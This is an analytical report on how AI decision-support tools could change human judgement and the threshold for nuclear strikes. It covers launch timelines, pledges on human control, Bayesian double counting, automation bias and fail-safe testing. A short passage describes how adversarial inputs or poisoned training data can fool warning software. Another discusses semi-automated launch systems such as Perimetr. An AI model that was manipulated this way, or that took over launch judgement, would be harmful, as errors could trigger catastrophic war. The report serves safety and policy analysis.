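# How AI decision support changes judgement and the threshold for action in nuclear crises

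## How are nuclear crisis decisions made, and where does AI enter?

A nuclear crisis is a confrontation in which the leaders of a nuclear-armed state may have to decide whether to use nuclear weapons, often without knowing whether the other side is about to use its own. Nine states have such weapons. Each needs sensors and analysts to find out what is happening, a way to present options to whoever has the authority to decide, and communication links to carry orders to its forces. In the United States, this apparatus is called nuclear command, control and communications. By one estimate in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), it consists of 250 separate systems. It must meet two competing demands, which *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) describes as an "always/never" requirement: the weapons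 must always work when the president orders their use, and must never go off otherwise.

Militaries now use artificial intelligence in some of the work that informs nuclear crisis decisions. This report concerns decision-support systems, which give a human decision-maker estimates, warnings, options or recommendations but leave the choice to that person. The open question is whether people decide differently with such a system than without it. Most of the public detail about how these decisions are made concerns the United States, so the American procedure is the one outsiders can follow step by step.

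### From sensor to order

Only the president can order the use of American nuclear weapons. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) traces this rule to a 1948 National Security Council paper, and the Pentagon reaffirmed it in 2024.

*The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) works through a Russian missile attack minute by minute. Blair had been a launch officer for America's land-based Minuteman missiles and later became a leading critic of the plans for firing them quickly (National Security Archive, 2019). The sequence begins with early warning, in which satellites, radars and analysts detect and assess a possible missile attack. About a minute after launch, an infrared satellite detects the hot exhaust. By the fourth minute, crews at two headquarters must report their confidence that the threat is real as none, medium or high. The two headquarters are NORAD, the joint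 US-Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America, and Strategic Command, which runs the US nuclear forces.

If the answer is medium or high, officers notify the president and dial the available advisers into a conference. At about the ninth minute, the head of Strategic Command describes the threat, the possible responses and their consequences, and recommends a response. The briefing takes about a minute. The advisers only listen unless the president asks for their views.

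Ground radars detect the missiles in mid-flight between the 10th and the 15th minute. Under American procedure, two independent sources that work on different physical principles, usually infrared and radar, must both register an attack before analysts assess it as a viable threat. The military calls this dual phenomenology. On Blair's timetable, however, a president can be hearing about strike options before the radars have confirmed the attack.

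The president then has until about the 17th minute to choose. If the president orders a launch, the Pentagon's war room checks the president's identity with a code and sends missile crews an order about half the length of a tweet. The crews authenticate the order and fire. Russian warheads start to land a few minutes later.

A missile from Russian territory takes around 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine near the American coast takes perhaps half that, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. These flight times compare with Blair's steps as follows.

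| Minutes after launch | Step | Minutes left, land-based missile | Minutes left, submarine-launched missile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Satellite detects the exhaust | 29 | 14 |
| 4 | Warning crews report their confidence | 26 | 11 |
| 9–10 | President hears the threat and the options | 20–21 | 5–6 |
| 10–15 | Radars confirm the attack | 15–20 | 0–5 |
| 17 | President announces a decision | 13 | None |
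| 18–20 | War room sends the launch order | 10–12 | None |
| 22–27 | US land-based missiles leave their silos | 3–8 | None |

The last column is a calculation that assumes every step takes as long as it does for a land-based missile. In a real submarine attack, the crews and the president would have to shorten or skip steps, or accept that the first warheads would land before any reply. Britain has even less time, since a missile from the Russian enclave of Kaliningrad would reach London in about six minutes, according to The Independent.

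Estimates of the time left for the president to decide vary. Blair's timetable allows roughly seven minutes. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) reports that analysts expect less than 10, while Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, estimates two or three at best. These are all reconstructions, and they differ mainly in how much time they allow for ruling out a false alarm before the decision and launching the missiles after it.

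A fast decision is needed for only one option, launch on warning, which means ordering retaliation after sensors detect an attack but before its warheads land. *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), an Institute for Defense Analyses study required by Congress, explains why the pressure falls on land-based missiles. Bombers can take off, given enough warning, and submarines on patrol are very hard to find, but a missile in a silo cannot move. Supporters of launch on warning say it makes a disarming first strike look hopeless to Russia, while critics say the rush could start a war by mistake.

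Chambers and colleagues want to keep the option to launch on warning, but they think a president would rarely need it. Enough weapons would survive at sea to retaliate later, and successive administrations have had a policy of not relying on launch on warning. A president can always wait, and the time limit applies only to this one option.

### When the crisis lasts for days

Chambers and colleagues rank surprise attack, which dominates the public picture of nuclear decisions, as the most dangerous but least likely of the extreme cases they consider. They think a quick nuclear decision is most likely to arise in a regional war, after the opponent has already used a nuclear weapon. For example, Russia might use one in the Baltics, hoping to split NATO before it could agree on a response. The president would then have hours or a few days to decide, with no fixed deadline. The pressure would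 come from the fear of a further strike, a worsening battlefield and weakening resolve among allies.

A third case is an attempt to destroy an opponent's weapons before it can launch them. Suppose intelligence shows North Korea preparing to move its mobile launchers out of their garrisons. The launchers are much harder to hit once they disperse, so leaders may believe they are running out of time to strike, even though nobody has fired anything.

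Leaders have more options in these slower crises. They can raise the alert level by sending more submarines to sea and readying bombers, which protects the forces and also sends a signal. They can threaten or negotiate, strike with conventional weapons, or use nuclear weapons first. National Security Council meetings replace the emergency call, military staffs adapt existing plans or write new ones, and the discussion moves back and forth between what is happening and what to do about it.

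Radar can confirm a missile track, but people have to judge whether an opponent's troop movement is a bluff, or whether one nuclear strike will be followed by ten more. Chambers and colleagues think a massive launch in response to a non-existent attack is extremely unlikely, and they worry more about leaders misreading a real conflict in a hurry. They also describe the opposite mistake, in which a president hesitates over a sound assessment and the opponent strikes again. Most of the senior people who would take part in these decisions have had very little practice making them.

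If that ranking is right, the slower crisis deserves at least as much attention as the 30-minute one. In a slower crisis, software has more information to summarise and more people to advise.

### Where a machine's advice can enter

A decision-support system can enter at four points: detecting an event, interpreting it, helping leaders deliberate, and drawing up their options. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), the record of a roundtable with more than 60 specialists, lists eight uses, but several, such as weapons research and maintenance, do not involve advising anyone during a crisis.

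Detection is the oldest case. Austin Long, a former Joint Staff official now at MIT, notes in the Federation's report that American computers already process infrared and radar data in a highly automated way. Human analysts then judge the result in light of the international situation. Machine learning adds to this process, though the public examples are still in development. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software that Northrop Grumman was building for the US Space Force in 2024. It uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether the object is a missile, so that operators see fewer false tracks. Long thinks the added risk of an AI false alarm is modest compared with the risk already present in the semi-automated system. Others at the roundtable thought that using AI to combine data from warning sites might make an accidental error more likely.

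Machine learning is already used routinely for interpretation. The US agency that handles satellite imagery uses it for much of its initial processing because there are too many pictures for human analysts to review, and much American targeting, both nuclear and conventional, relies on those pictures. *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball, 2026) quotes the head of Strategic Command, who told Congress in March 2026 that AI was "now integral" to the command's mission. The phrase is too broad to show whether any AI output reaches the people who assess a missile warning. In September 2026, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced a more ambitious plan to develop technology that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence and point out connections that analysts might miss. Agahi worries about such tools because recognising a launch and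 knowing whether it is a threat are separate skills, and the second requires political context that the software may lack.

The established aid to deliberation is the "Black Book", a binder of reference material for a president who must choose quickly. Chambers and colleagues reported in 2019 that the Air Force was leading work on a digital decision-support tool for presidents. They compared the need for such a tool with the use of hurricane models in other emergencies. They gave no indication that the tool would use AI.

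Long describes how the binder could become an AI adviser in small steps. The same pages could be put on a tablet, then supplemented with three-dimensional displays and links to databases. The program could then guess what the president is trying to find out, and finally recommend courses of action with their pros and cons. Each step looks reasonable on its own, but he thinks each probably adds risk. Such an adviser remains a proposal, though it has defenders. New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* argues that a president with only minutes to decide could weigh the military effects and civilian deaths of alternative strikes more carefully with such a tool than without one. That comparison is fair, since the alternative to machine advice is a one-minute briefing.

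The last point where AI enters is the preparation of options. Planners already use modelling software for tasks such as routing bombers, and Long expects AI to help most with adaptive planning, the military's term for creating nuclear options that no existing plan contains. Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, fears this development, in which a leader under attack would receive a menu of countermoves written by algorithms. Most public statements on the subject describe what AI will or could do. GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander*, a report from an August 2026 event, describes decision-support and wargaming tools that AI can provide to leaders, but does not state that leaders already have them.

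Specialists give seemingly incompatible accounts of how far AI has entered nuclear decision-making. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) write that nuclear uses are "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, apart from work such as cybersecurity. They write that the department is adopting AI for intelligence analysis, planning and office work, and has used it in operations against Iran. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* denies that militaries are adopting AI for nuclear decision-making. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, from September 2026, calls AI's nuclear role an emerging reality, citing intelligence analysis, targeting and decision support.

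Much of the disagreement about where AI enters nuclear decisions is about what counts as a nuclear decision. There is no public evidence that an AI adviser takes part in the president's choice on the emergency call. A wider definition also includes the intelligence the president has read in the preceding week, and AI probably already contributes to that, because the same agencies supply both conventional and nuclear planners. The wider definition is more useful for studying how AI affects judgement.

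Outsiders know much less about other nuclear states. The Irregular Warfare Center says the United States, Russia and China are all rapidly integrating AI into their nuclear infrastructure, but this claim describes a general trend and is hard to tie to any identified Russian or Chinese system. The best-documented foreign example is decades old and involved no AI in the modern sense. The Soviet Union, whose leaders trusted neither a successor nor their generals with the launch decision, built a semi-automated system called Perimetr. Once someone had activated it and certain conditions held, it would enable a launch without further action by the leadership. Long thinks a regime with similar fears might one day be tempted to use AI as a substitute for a dead leader.

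Wherever such a system is used, its users can make two opposite errors. Automation bias is following a machine's output more than its accuracy or the other evidence warrants. For example, an officer might report an attack because it appears on a screen, even though the radars that should detect it detect nothing. Algorithm aversion is rejecting a machine's output even though it is correct or more reliable than the alternative, as when the same officer dismisses a real warning after one false alarm the month before. Kimball describes automation bias more loosely as the tendency of stressed people to trust advanced computers over their own judgement, which would be a mistake only where their own judgement was better.

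### What governments have promised

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have endorsed human control in some form, according to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026. The list has no entry for Israel or North Korea.

Nuclear-armed states' statements on human control of nuclear weapons differ in wording and scope. In August 2022 the United States, Britain and France committed to keeping humans in control of and involved in "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The United States repeated the substance of this commitment in May 2026, under President Trump, and added "in all cases". The joint statement by Presidents Biden and Xi in November 2024 was narrower, affirming human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In a white paper a year later, China called for humans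 to bear the ultimate responsibility and for weapons systems to stay under human control. Russia told the 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that human involvement and judgement play "a decisive role". India said in February 2026 that nuclear decisions would remain under human control, and Pakistan supports the principle and urges every nuclear-armed state to adopt it.

In a policy statement in the defence act for 2025, the US Congress declared that AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's nuclear decision. The UN General Assembly went further in December 2025, urging nuclear states in resolution 80/23 to publish doctrines that put any AI in nuclear command under human control and oversight.

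The 2022 formula comes closest of these to covering advice, because "informing" a decision includes warning and analysis. But it requires only that humans stay in control and take part, and doesn't limit how much of what they read a machine has selected or written. The Pentagon's 2012 definition of a human "in the loop" covers weapons that need an operator to select and authorise each target, and a president who accepted a program's recommendation after ten seconds would meet it.

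Advice can shape a leader's judgement before a decision while leaving the leader's authority intact. It can make an attack seem more or less likely, draw attention to one report over another, or change how sure a leader feels the need to be before acting. The Nuclear Threat Initiative asks what meaningful control would amount to if leaders relied on AI-generated assessments, or if events moved too fast for them to keep up any other way. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* raises the same objection about the options leaders are given as well as the information. Concern about AI's influence is not limited to campaigners. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, argues that only human leaders should make launch decisions. He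 also warns that using AI to merge many data sources may give those leaders false confidence in what they see.

### Turning the promise into practice

The nuclear powers have not agreed on definitions or limits for AI in nuclear operations, and the major ones are not in active talks about how to implement human control. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (November 2026) argues that security agreements between states must turn the broad principle of human control into operational safeguards.

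Kimball proposes that algorithms that assist early warning have no physical connection to launch systems, and that AI not select targets, either in war plans or during a nuclear conflict. Kimball also proposes that nuclear states report regularly to a standing group of experts on the AI tools they use in command and control, and that they give up postures that call for prompt retaliation. The Federation of American Scientists' report suggests tightly bounded roles for decision-support tools, clear records of who is accountable for what, and a rule that no tool may shift from a supporting role to a more sensitive one without fresh review, testing and authorisation. It also suggests that evaluators test the people and the software together under realistic conditions, including false alarms and deliberate manipulation.

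These measures address different dangers. Cutting the link between warning software and launch systems prevents a machine from starting a war by itself, but officers would still read the same assessments. A ban on AI targeting would remove one source of ready-made options. Only testing people and software together could show whether the advice changes their conclusions.

Such testing could be part of fail-safe reviews, which the Nuclear Threat Initiative defines as comprehensive, independent and periodic examinations of whether nuclear and related systems are as safe as possible from accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. The United States has a precedent. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress ordered an independent review of the safety, security and reliability of nuclear weapons, their command systems and the warning network in the defence act for 2022, and that the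 Biden administration endorsed it. The Initiative now wants every nuclear-armed state to conduct reviews that take account of AI. It argues that earlier reviewers could assume that systems behave largely as designed, that testing can validate them and that human judgement remains central, but that AI may undermine all three assumptions.

A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 told the Pentagon to adopt advanced AI faster while keeping it steerable and accountable. It also gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its directive on autonomy in weapon systems (Washington Examiner, *Trump says humans control the bomb. The code doesn’t know that yet*, 2026). Rules for autonomous weapons do not fit decision-support software well, because it only advises. A fail-safe review could cover this software if the reviewers compared the judgements of trained officers who used it with those of officers who worked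 without it.

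## What would it mean for AI to change judgement or the threshold for action?

Suppose a fail-safe review makes that comparison, and the officers with AI recommend a strike more often than the officers without it. This could be reassuring or alarming, depending on the cause. The software may have detected a real attack that the other officers missed, or it may have made its users more confident than the evidence justified. Or its users may have been no more confident than the other officers but recommended a strike anyway. Basic probability theory helps distinguish these explanations. The theory is not specific to nuclear weapons, and most of the experiments that use it come from medicine, simulated court cases and psychology laboratories.

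### How much an alarm is worth

An alarm with an excellent track record can still be wrong most of the time. What it means depends on the base rate, which is how likely an attack was before the alarm arrived. Bayes' rule combines the two, and it is simplest in odds: the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't. A probability of 20%, for instance, is odds of 1 to 4. The rule is:

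odds of attack after the alarm = odds before the alarm × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the chance of getting this alarm if there is an attack, divided by the chance of getting it if there is none.

In an invented example, a detector catches 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm in 0.1% of quiet periods, where a period is whatever stretch of time its operators assess at once. The likelihood ratio of an alarm is 0.99 / 0.001, or 990. If an attack comes in 1 period in 10,000, a million periods would contain 100 attacks and 999,900 quiet periods. The detector would catch 99 of the attacks and give about 1,000 false alarms. Only about 9% of the roughly 1,100 alarms would be real, despite the high likelihood ratio.

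If the same detector is used in a severe crisis, where the base rate is 1 in 100, a million such periods would contain 10,000 attacks. The detector would catch 9,900 of them and give about 990 false alarms, so an alarm would now mean a 91% chance of attack, even though the detector is no more accurate than before. Someone who hears "99% accurate" and concludes that an attack is 99% likely has ignored the base rate, and in the quiet case that estimate is far too high.

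The absence of a warning is also evidence. In the crisis, if the detector gives no warning, the probability of attack should fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 9,900. AI can therefore change a decision by reassuring people, and if the reassurance is wrong, they may miss an attack.

### How sure a leader must be

Knowing the probability doesn't settle what to do, because the two possible mistakes have different costs. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, write down the standard rule for radiologists deciding whether a patient needs treatment, and it carries over directly. Let p be the probability of attack, C_f the loss from acting on a false alarm, and C_m the extra loss from not acting on a real attack. Acting has an expected loss of (1 − p) × C_f, and holding back has an expected loss of p × C_m. Acting is the better bet when

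p > C_f / (C_f + C_m)

The right-hand side is the action threshold.

For launch on warning, C_m covers only the extra loss from not launching before impact, chiefly the chance to use silo-based missiles that the attack would otherwise destroy. It leaves out the cities that the attack destroys, because warheads already in flight will land whether or not the president fires back. Chambers and colleagues expect enough American weapons to survive at sea for a later retaliation, which makes C_m fairly small compared with the loss from starting a nuclear war by mistake. That pushes the threshold for launching towards 100%.

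A government that doubts its weapons would survive an attack has a larger C_m and so a lower threshold. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, argue that such governments will also find risky automation more attractive, because they fear losing the ability to retaliate. If so, the leaders with the lowest thresholds may be the ones using the riskiest systems.

Different steps have different thresholds. Sending more submarines to sea does little harm if the alarm is false and could save much of the force if it is real. If C_m is 49 times C_f, again an invented figure, the threshold for raising the alert is 2%. If C_f is 19 times C_m for a strike, also an invented figure, the threshold is 95%. The quiet-period alarm, at 9%, then justifies raising the alert, but neither it nor the crisis alarm, at 91%, justifies a strike.

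Thresholds also exist lower down the chain. An AI tool that raised the warning crews' reported confidence from "none" to "medium" would start the emergency call, even if it never changed how sure the president had to be before firing.

### When the same evidence counts twice

In the quiet-period example, the probability of an attack after the alarm is 9%. An AI system then reads the detector's data and produces a summary concluding that an attack is under way. If the official on the call treats the summary as independent evidence, as reliable as the detector, the odds go up by another factor of 990 and the probability rises to about 99%, above the 95% needed for a strike.

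The jump is a mistake, because the software worked from the same infrared data as the detector. Whatever caused a false alarm in the detector would probably make the summary wrong too. If the summary adds nothing to the alarm, the right answer is still 9%. Two independent detectors would justify 99%, because both would give a false alarm in only about one in a million quiet periods. This is the reasoning behind the American requirement for dual phenomenology, since a fault that affects an infrared sensor is unlikely to affect a radar at the same moment.

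*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example. A disease affects 0.1% of people, and a doctor and an AI each catch 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy patients. A flag from either one raises the chance of disease to 6.5%, and independent flags from both raise it to 83.1%. When the doctor and the AI look at the same X-ray, their flags may not be independent, and a doctor who treats them as if they were can overestimate the chance of disease. Economists call this error correlation neglect.

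In their general model, the person and the AI each see some clues from a common pool, and the overlap is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. A perfectly rational person never does worse, on average, for having the AI, but someone who treats its advice as independent of their own clues can, because they count the shared clues twice. With moderate overlap, that person does worse with a weak AI than with none, though a strong enough AI makes up for the double counting. With high overlap, it is always better to let either the person or the AI decide alone.

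Improving the software doesn't reduce its overlap with what the person knows, as long as it keeps drawing on the same pool of clues. It picks up more of them, but the proportion the person already knows stays about the same. Early warning looks like a field with high overlap, since the pool is a fixed set of satellites and radars whose output the analysts also see. New sensors would help more than better analysis of data from the old ones. The model is about estimating a quantity, with a penalty for the size of the error, so its exact boundaries don't carry over to a decision to strike, although the problem of double counting does.

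An AI summary may still deserve some weight, because officials don't extract everything from raw sensor data. Software might detect, for example, that a track has the wrong speed for a missile. The weight depends on how much more likely this particular summary would be in a real attack than in a false alarm that had already got past the detector. To justify raising the probability of an attack from 9% to 95%, the summary would have to be about 190 times more likely in a real attack.

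Experts do double count. Agarwal and colleagues gave 227 professional radiologists chest X-rays to assess, sometimes with predictions from an AI that had read the same images. The AI was more accurate than 78% of them, yet having its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average. To find out why, the researchers fitted a version of Bayes' rule with adjustable weights:

log odds after the advice = b × log likelihood ratio of the AI's prediction + d × log odds from the radiologist's own reading

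Someone who updates correctly has b and d equal to 1 and allows for the overlap between the two readings. In the best-fitting version, b was 0.26, d was 0.88, and the radiologists did not allow for the overlap. So they gave the AI too little weight and counted the shared evidence twice.

These errors do not cancel out in the nuclear example, and a sceptical user can still be misled, though more slowly than a trusting one. If the official gives the AI summary a weight of 0.26 and changes nothing else, the probability still rises from 9% to 37%, even though the evidence should not have changed it.

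Officials can also count evidence twice through the base rate. Suppose the AI's estimate of 91% already takes account of the political crisis. An official who thinks "91%, and relations are terrible as well" counts the crisis again. In this example the crisis multiplies the odds by about 100, so the official would end up at 99.9%. This mistake would be easier to avoid if the system reported the likelihood ratio instead of a final probability, though a tired official would then have more to work out.

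The wording of advice may also affect how much people change their judgement. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) showed 377 Americans photographs of faces and asked how likely each person was to be over 21. Participants then saw an AI's verdict, such as "More likely Over 21", with no probability attached. They changed their estimates most when the verdict contradicted a judgement they had been nearly certain of. Bayes' rule with a fixed likelihood ratio gives roughly the opposite pattern, with small changes in probability near certainty and larger ones in the middle. Telling half the participants how accurate the AI was did not remove the pattern.

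A leader who is almost sure that no attack is coming is about as certain as those participants were when they changed their judgements most. But the parallel is loose. Half the people in the photographs were over 21, so a participant who was nearly certain after a glance at a face may well have needed correcting. The belief that nuclear attacks are rare rests on much more evidence than that.

### Good detectors and cautious ones

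Signal detection theory separates two easily confused qualities of a human or machine detector, its sensitivity and its criterion. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) sets out the basic version. Real attacks tend to produce stronger evidence than harmless events, but the two ranges of strength overlap. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the averages of the two ranges, measured in standard deviations. The criterion is how strong the evidence must be before the detector reports an attack.

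Changing the criterion reduces one kind of error but increases the other. The invented detector has a sensitivity of about 5.4, if both ranges follow the bell curve. Its makers could reset it to give a false alarm in 1 quiet period in 100,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, but it would then catch about 88% of attacks instead of 99%. At the low base rate, the chance that an alarm signals a real attack would rise from 9% to about 90%, but twelve times as many attacks would go unreported. Only higher sensitivity reduces both errors together. A claim that new software cuts false alarms is therefore incomplete without the change in missed attacks.

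The best criterion follows from the threshold rule. It is the likelihood ratio at which acting starts to be worthwhile:

best criterion = (odds against an attack beforehand) × C_f / C_m

Meeting the invented 95% threshold for a strike requires evidence that is about 190,000 times as likely in an attack as in its absence if the base rate of attack is 1 in 10,000, and about 1,900 times as likely if the base rate is 1 in 100. The alarm is 990 times as likely in an attack as in its absence, so it falls short of the threshold in both cases.

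A person with an imperfect alarm should have two criteria, a looser one after the alarm sounds and a stricter one while it is silent. Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, calculated how much such a person could gain and found that the gains over the better of the two alone are often small. If the person and the alarm each have a sensitivity of 1, their combined sensitivity can reach about 1.3. When attacks and harmless events are equally common, this raises the share of correct judgements from 69% to 74%. With an alarm half as sensitive, the same person can reach 1.08 at best. With one twice as sensitive, they can reach 2.06, which is hardly better than the alarm by itself.

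Those gains assume that the person trusts the alarm exactly as much as it deserves. Someone who trusts a weak alarm too much can do worse than with no alarm, but trusting it too little doesn't carry that risk. With a strong alarm, the danger is trusting it too little, because a person who keeps overruling it will do worse than the alarm alone. In the laboratory studies that Meyer and Kuchar review, people tended to make both mistakes, giving too much weight to useless alarms and too little to good ones. None of these studies involved nuclear warning. The calculations also assume that the person and the alarm have independent information, so the gains would be even smaller if they shared sensors.

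The same framework can also measure how much a human in the loop contributes. Douer and Meyer's score is the share of uncertainty about the person's choice that remains once the machine's output is known. It is 1 if the person's choices are unrelated to the machine's output and 0 if the output fully determines them. In their two laboratory experiments, participants generally contributed less when the system was much better than they were, even though they always made the final choice. A leader who accepted every recommendation would score 0. The score does not measure whether deferring was wise, because following an excellent machine also lowers it.

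### Four routes to more strikes

AI could make strikes more frequent by improving the evidence, by leading people to misjudge the evidence, by lowering the threshold at which they act, or by changing how bad they think the consequences would be. The table shows an officer who, without AI, believes an attack is 91% likely and would need to be 95% sure to recommend a strike. The numbers are again invented.

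| What the AI changes | Probability the evidence supports | Probability the officer believes | Probability the officer needs | C_f / C_m in the officer's view | Recommends a strike? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no AI) | 91% | 91% | 95% | 19 | No |
| Better signal | 97% | 97% | 95% | 19 | Yes |
| Mis-weighted signal | 91% | 97% | 95% | 19 | Yes |
| Lower threshold | 91% | 91% | 90% | 19 | Yes |
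| Changed view of the costs | 91% | 91% | 90% | 9 | Yes |

AI might improve a signal by matching a radar track to an infrared detection before anyone else did. It might also lead an officer to give a signal the wrong weight, for example by counting the same evidence twice. A lower threshold means that the officer acts on a weaker belief. This could happen even if the officer saw the same harm in acting or waiting, perhaps because, if things went wrong, a recommendation on the screen would partly justify the decision. The threshold could also fall if the AI changed the officer's view of that harm by predicting that the opponent would back down after a limited strike, or that the silos would be gone in six minutes. If that prediction is right, the lower threshold is reasonable.

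Anyone who recorded only the last column would see the same result four times. To tell the cases apart, researchers can record what people believe as well as what they do. If the belief has risen and people act at the same level of belief as before, either the evidence has changed or they weigh it differently. A researcher who wrote the scenario knows what the evidence supports and can tell which of these changed. If people now act at a lower level of belief, their threshold has fallen, and asking them how bad each mistake would be helps to show why.

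Green and Chen (2021), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, studied how 2,140 members of the public made two civilian decisions. In one, participants approved or rejected applications for government home-improvement loans. Some saw a computer's estimate of the risk that the applicant would default, with no recommendation attached. The estimates lowered the average perceived risk from 38.5% to 24.3%. The rejection rate went from 22.1% to 23.1%, a difference small enough to be chance, although the lower perceived risk should have reduced it sharply.

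The tool seems to have had two large effects that cancelled out, so counting only rejections would have suggested that it did nothing. Participants thought the applicants were safer, but they also became less willing to accept a given amount of risk. At a perceived risk of 30%, the chance of rejection rose from 8.7% to 18.8%. In the other task, deciding whether to jail defendants before trial, the tool instead made people more lenient at low perceived risk and harsher at high perceived risk, so their decisions followed risk more closely.

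Participants did not seem to notice this. Those who had seen the tool's estimates expressed less support for basing decisions on risk, but their stated priorities were otherwise unchanged. This suggests a lower threshold more than a changed view of the costs, at least for the loans.

Green and Chen did not ask anyone for both a risk estimate and a decision, because asking about risk would itself make people think harder about it. Instead, they used one group's average estimate to stand in for another group's beliefs. This is a weakness because the estimators earned a bonus for accuracy and the deciders did not. If the deciders paid less attention to the computer's reassuring figures, they would have perceived more risk than the researchers assumed they did, and that would look just like a lower threshold. Agarwal and colleagues instead asked each radiologist for a probability and a treatment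 recommendation on the same case. This links belief to action directly, but it introduces the priming that Green and Chen wanted to avoid. A nuclear study would ideally do both, with some players giving probabilities and others only making decisions.

Signal detection theory offers another check, which doesn't require asking people what they believe. A person using an alarm has two criteria for reporting an attack, one for when the alarm sounds and one for when it is silent. The right gap between them depends only on how good the alarm is, not on the person's skill or how bad each kind of error would be. If AI users become readier to report an attack whether or not the alarm sounds, they have become less cautious overall. If they become readier after an alarm and less ready during silence, they are giving the alarm more weight.

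Effects found in a web experiment may not appear among professionals. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, concludes that risk scores have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions in real courts. However, judges see hundreds of cases and can form habits around a tool, whereas no president has ever made this decision.

### Where the model runs out

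The best criterion depends on the base rate, the detector's sensitivity and the relative harm of false alarms and misses. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) uses these inputs to analyse whether a person should fire or abort when an automated weapon proposes a target, but all three are uncertain for a nuclear attack.

Nobody can put a figure on the loss from starting a nuclear war by mistake, and Horowitz and colleagues make the related point that it is hard to say how safe is safe enough. The formula needs only the ratio of C_f to C_m, but the evidence required depends heavily on that ratio. Ratios of 10, 100 and 1,000 give similar-looking thresholds of 91%, 99% and 99.9%, but reaching them from a base rate of 1 in 10,000 takes evidence with likelihood ratios of about 100,000, 1 million and 10 million. Some people would refuse the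 calculation and say that no warning could justify a launch, which amounts to a threshold of 100%. The rule is more useful in reverse, because researchers who know what someone believed and did can work out roughly what ratio that person was acting on, whether or not the person could have stated it.

The base rate is unknown, and the opponent can also change it. Meyer and Kuchar assume that events occur independently over time, which is reasonable for faulty parts on a production line. In a crisis, events are not independent, because each side treats the other's precautions as warning signs. Suppose the 9% alarm leads a government to raise its alert, as the 2% threshold advises, and the opponent takes this as preparation for war. If the chance of an attack then rises to 1 in 100, the next alarm from the same detector implies a 91% chance of attack. An alert that seemed low-risk has brought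 the government closer to a decision to strike. The alert's C_f should include that risk, so the alert threshold should be higher than 2%.

An opponent can also deliberately interfere with the detector. Horowitz and colleagues warn that carefully made inputs can cause a neural network to misidentify them with high confidence, and that tampering with training data can make a system learn the wrong thing. The detector's 0.1% false-alarm rate covers only accidental errors. Its 99% detection rate assumes that nobody has tried to hide the attack, so it is least believable for a planned surprise attack.

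A leader's own advisers may react to the AI too. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) models an adviser who can predict what an AI will recommend and knows that the client may consult it. The adviser's best move is to shift their own advice in the opposite direction. A general who thought the software was alarmist might therefore play down the threat to compensate, and a president who had not looked at the software would get a misleadingly calm briefing. The model is of civilian advice, and there is no evidence that generals do this. If they did, AI could change a president's judgement without the president ever seeing its output.

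Sensitivity is the input that engineers would most expect to measure, but no early-warning system has ever had a real nuclear missile attack to detect. Calibration is hard to check for the same reason. A system is well calibrated if attacks occur on about 90% of the occasions when it reports a 90% chance of one, and checking this takes many such occasions. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which is about testing how well people catch errors in AI-assisted work, describes a milder form of the problem. When there are only a few errors to find, people often catch all of them or none, and the formula for sensitivity then gives infinity. The usual remedy is to add half a success to the count of successes and one to the number of trials. With zero attacks, this gives an estimated detection rate of 50%, which comes entirely from the added numbers.

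Test launches and simulations can fill part of the gap. They show whether a sensor recognises a rocket and how software handles the attacks its designers thought of, but they can't supply the base rate. Missile-warning systems have operated since about 1960 without an attack. At 95% confidence, that record is consistent with any constant annual rate of attack up to about 4.5%, so it can't distinguish 1 in 100 a year from 1 in 10,000. In the invented example, a hundredfold difference changed the result from 9% to 91%.

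False alarms are easier to study because quiet periods are plentiful, but there are still too few to test a detector to the standard a strike would need. At the low base rate, a single alarm could justify a strike only if a detector that catches 99% of attacks gave a false alarm in no more than about 1 in 192,000 quiet periods. Demonstrating this with 95% confidence would take about 576,000 quiet periods without a false alarm, or about 66 years at one assessment an hour. Engineers could test faster by replaying recorded data, provided the sensors had not changed since the data was recorded. The count would have to start again after every substantial software update.

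## What do past false alarms and computer estimates show?

Early-warning crews have dealt with false alarms but never a real nuclear attack. There are enough records or testimony from three Cold War episodes and one naval disaster to examine what people believed at the time and how sure they needed to be before acting. None of the machines involved was AI in the modern sense.

### The Soviet score

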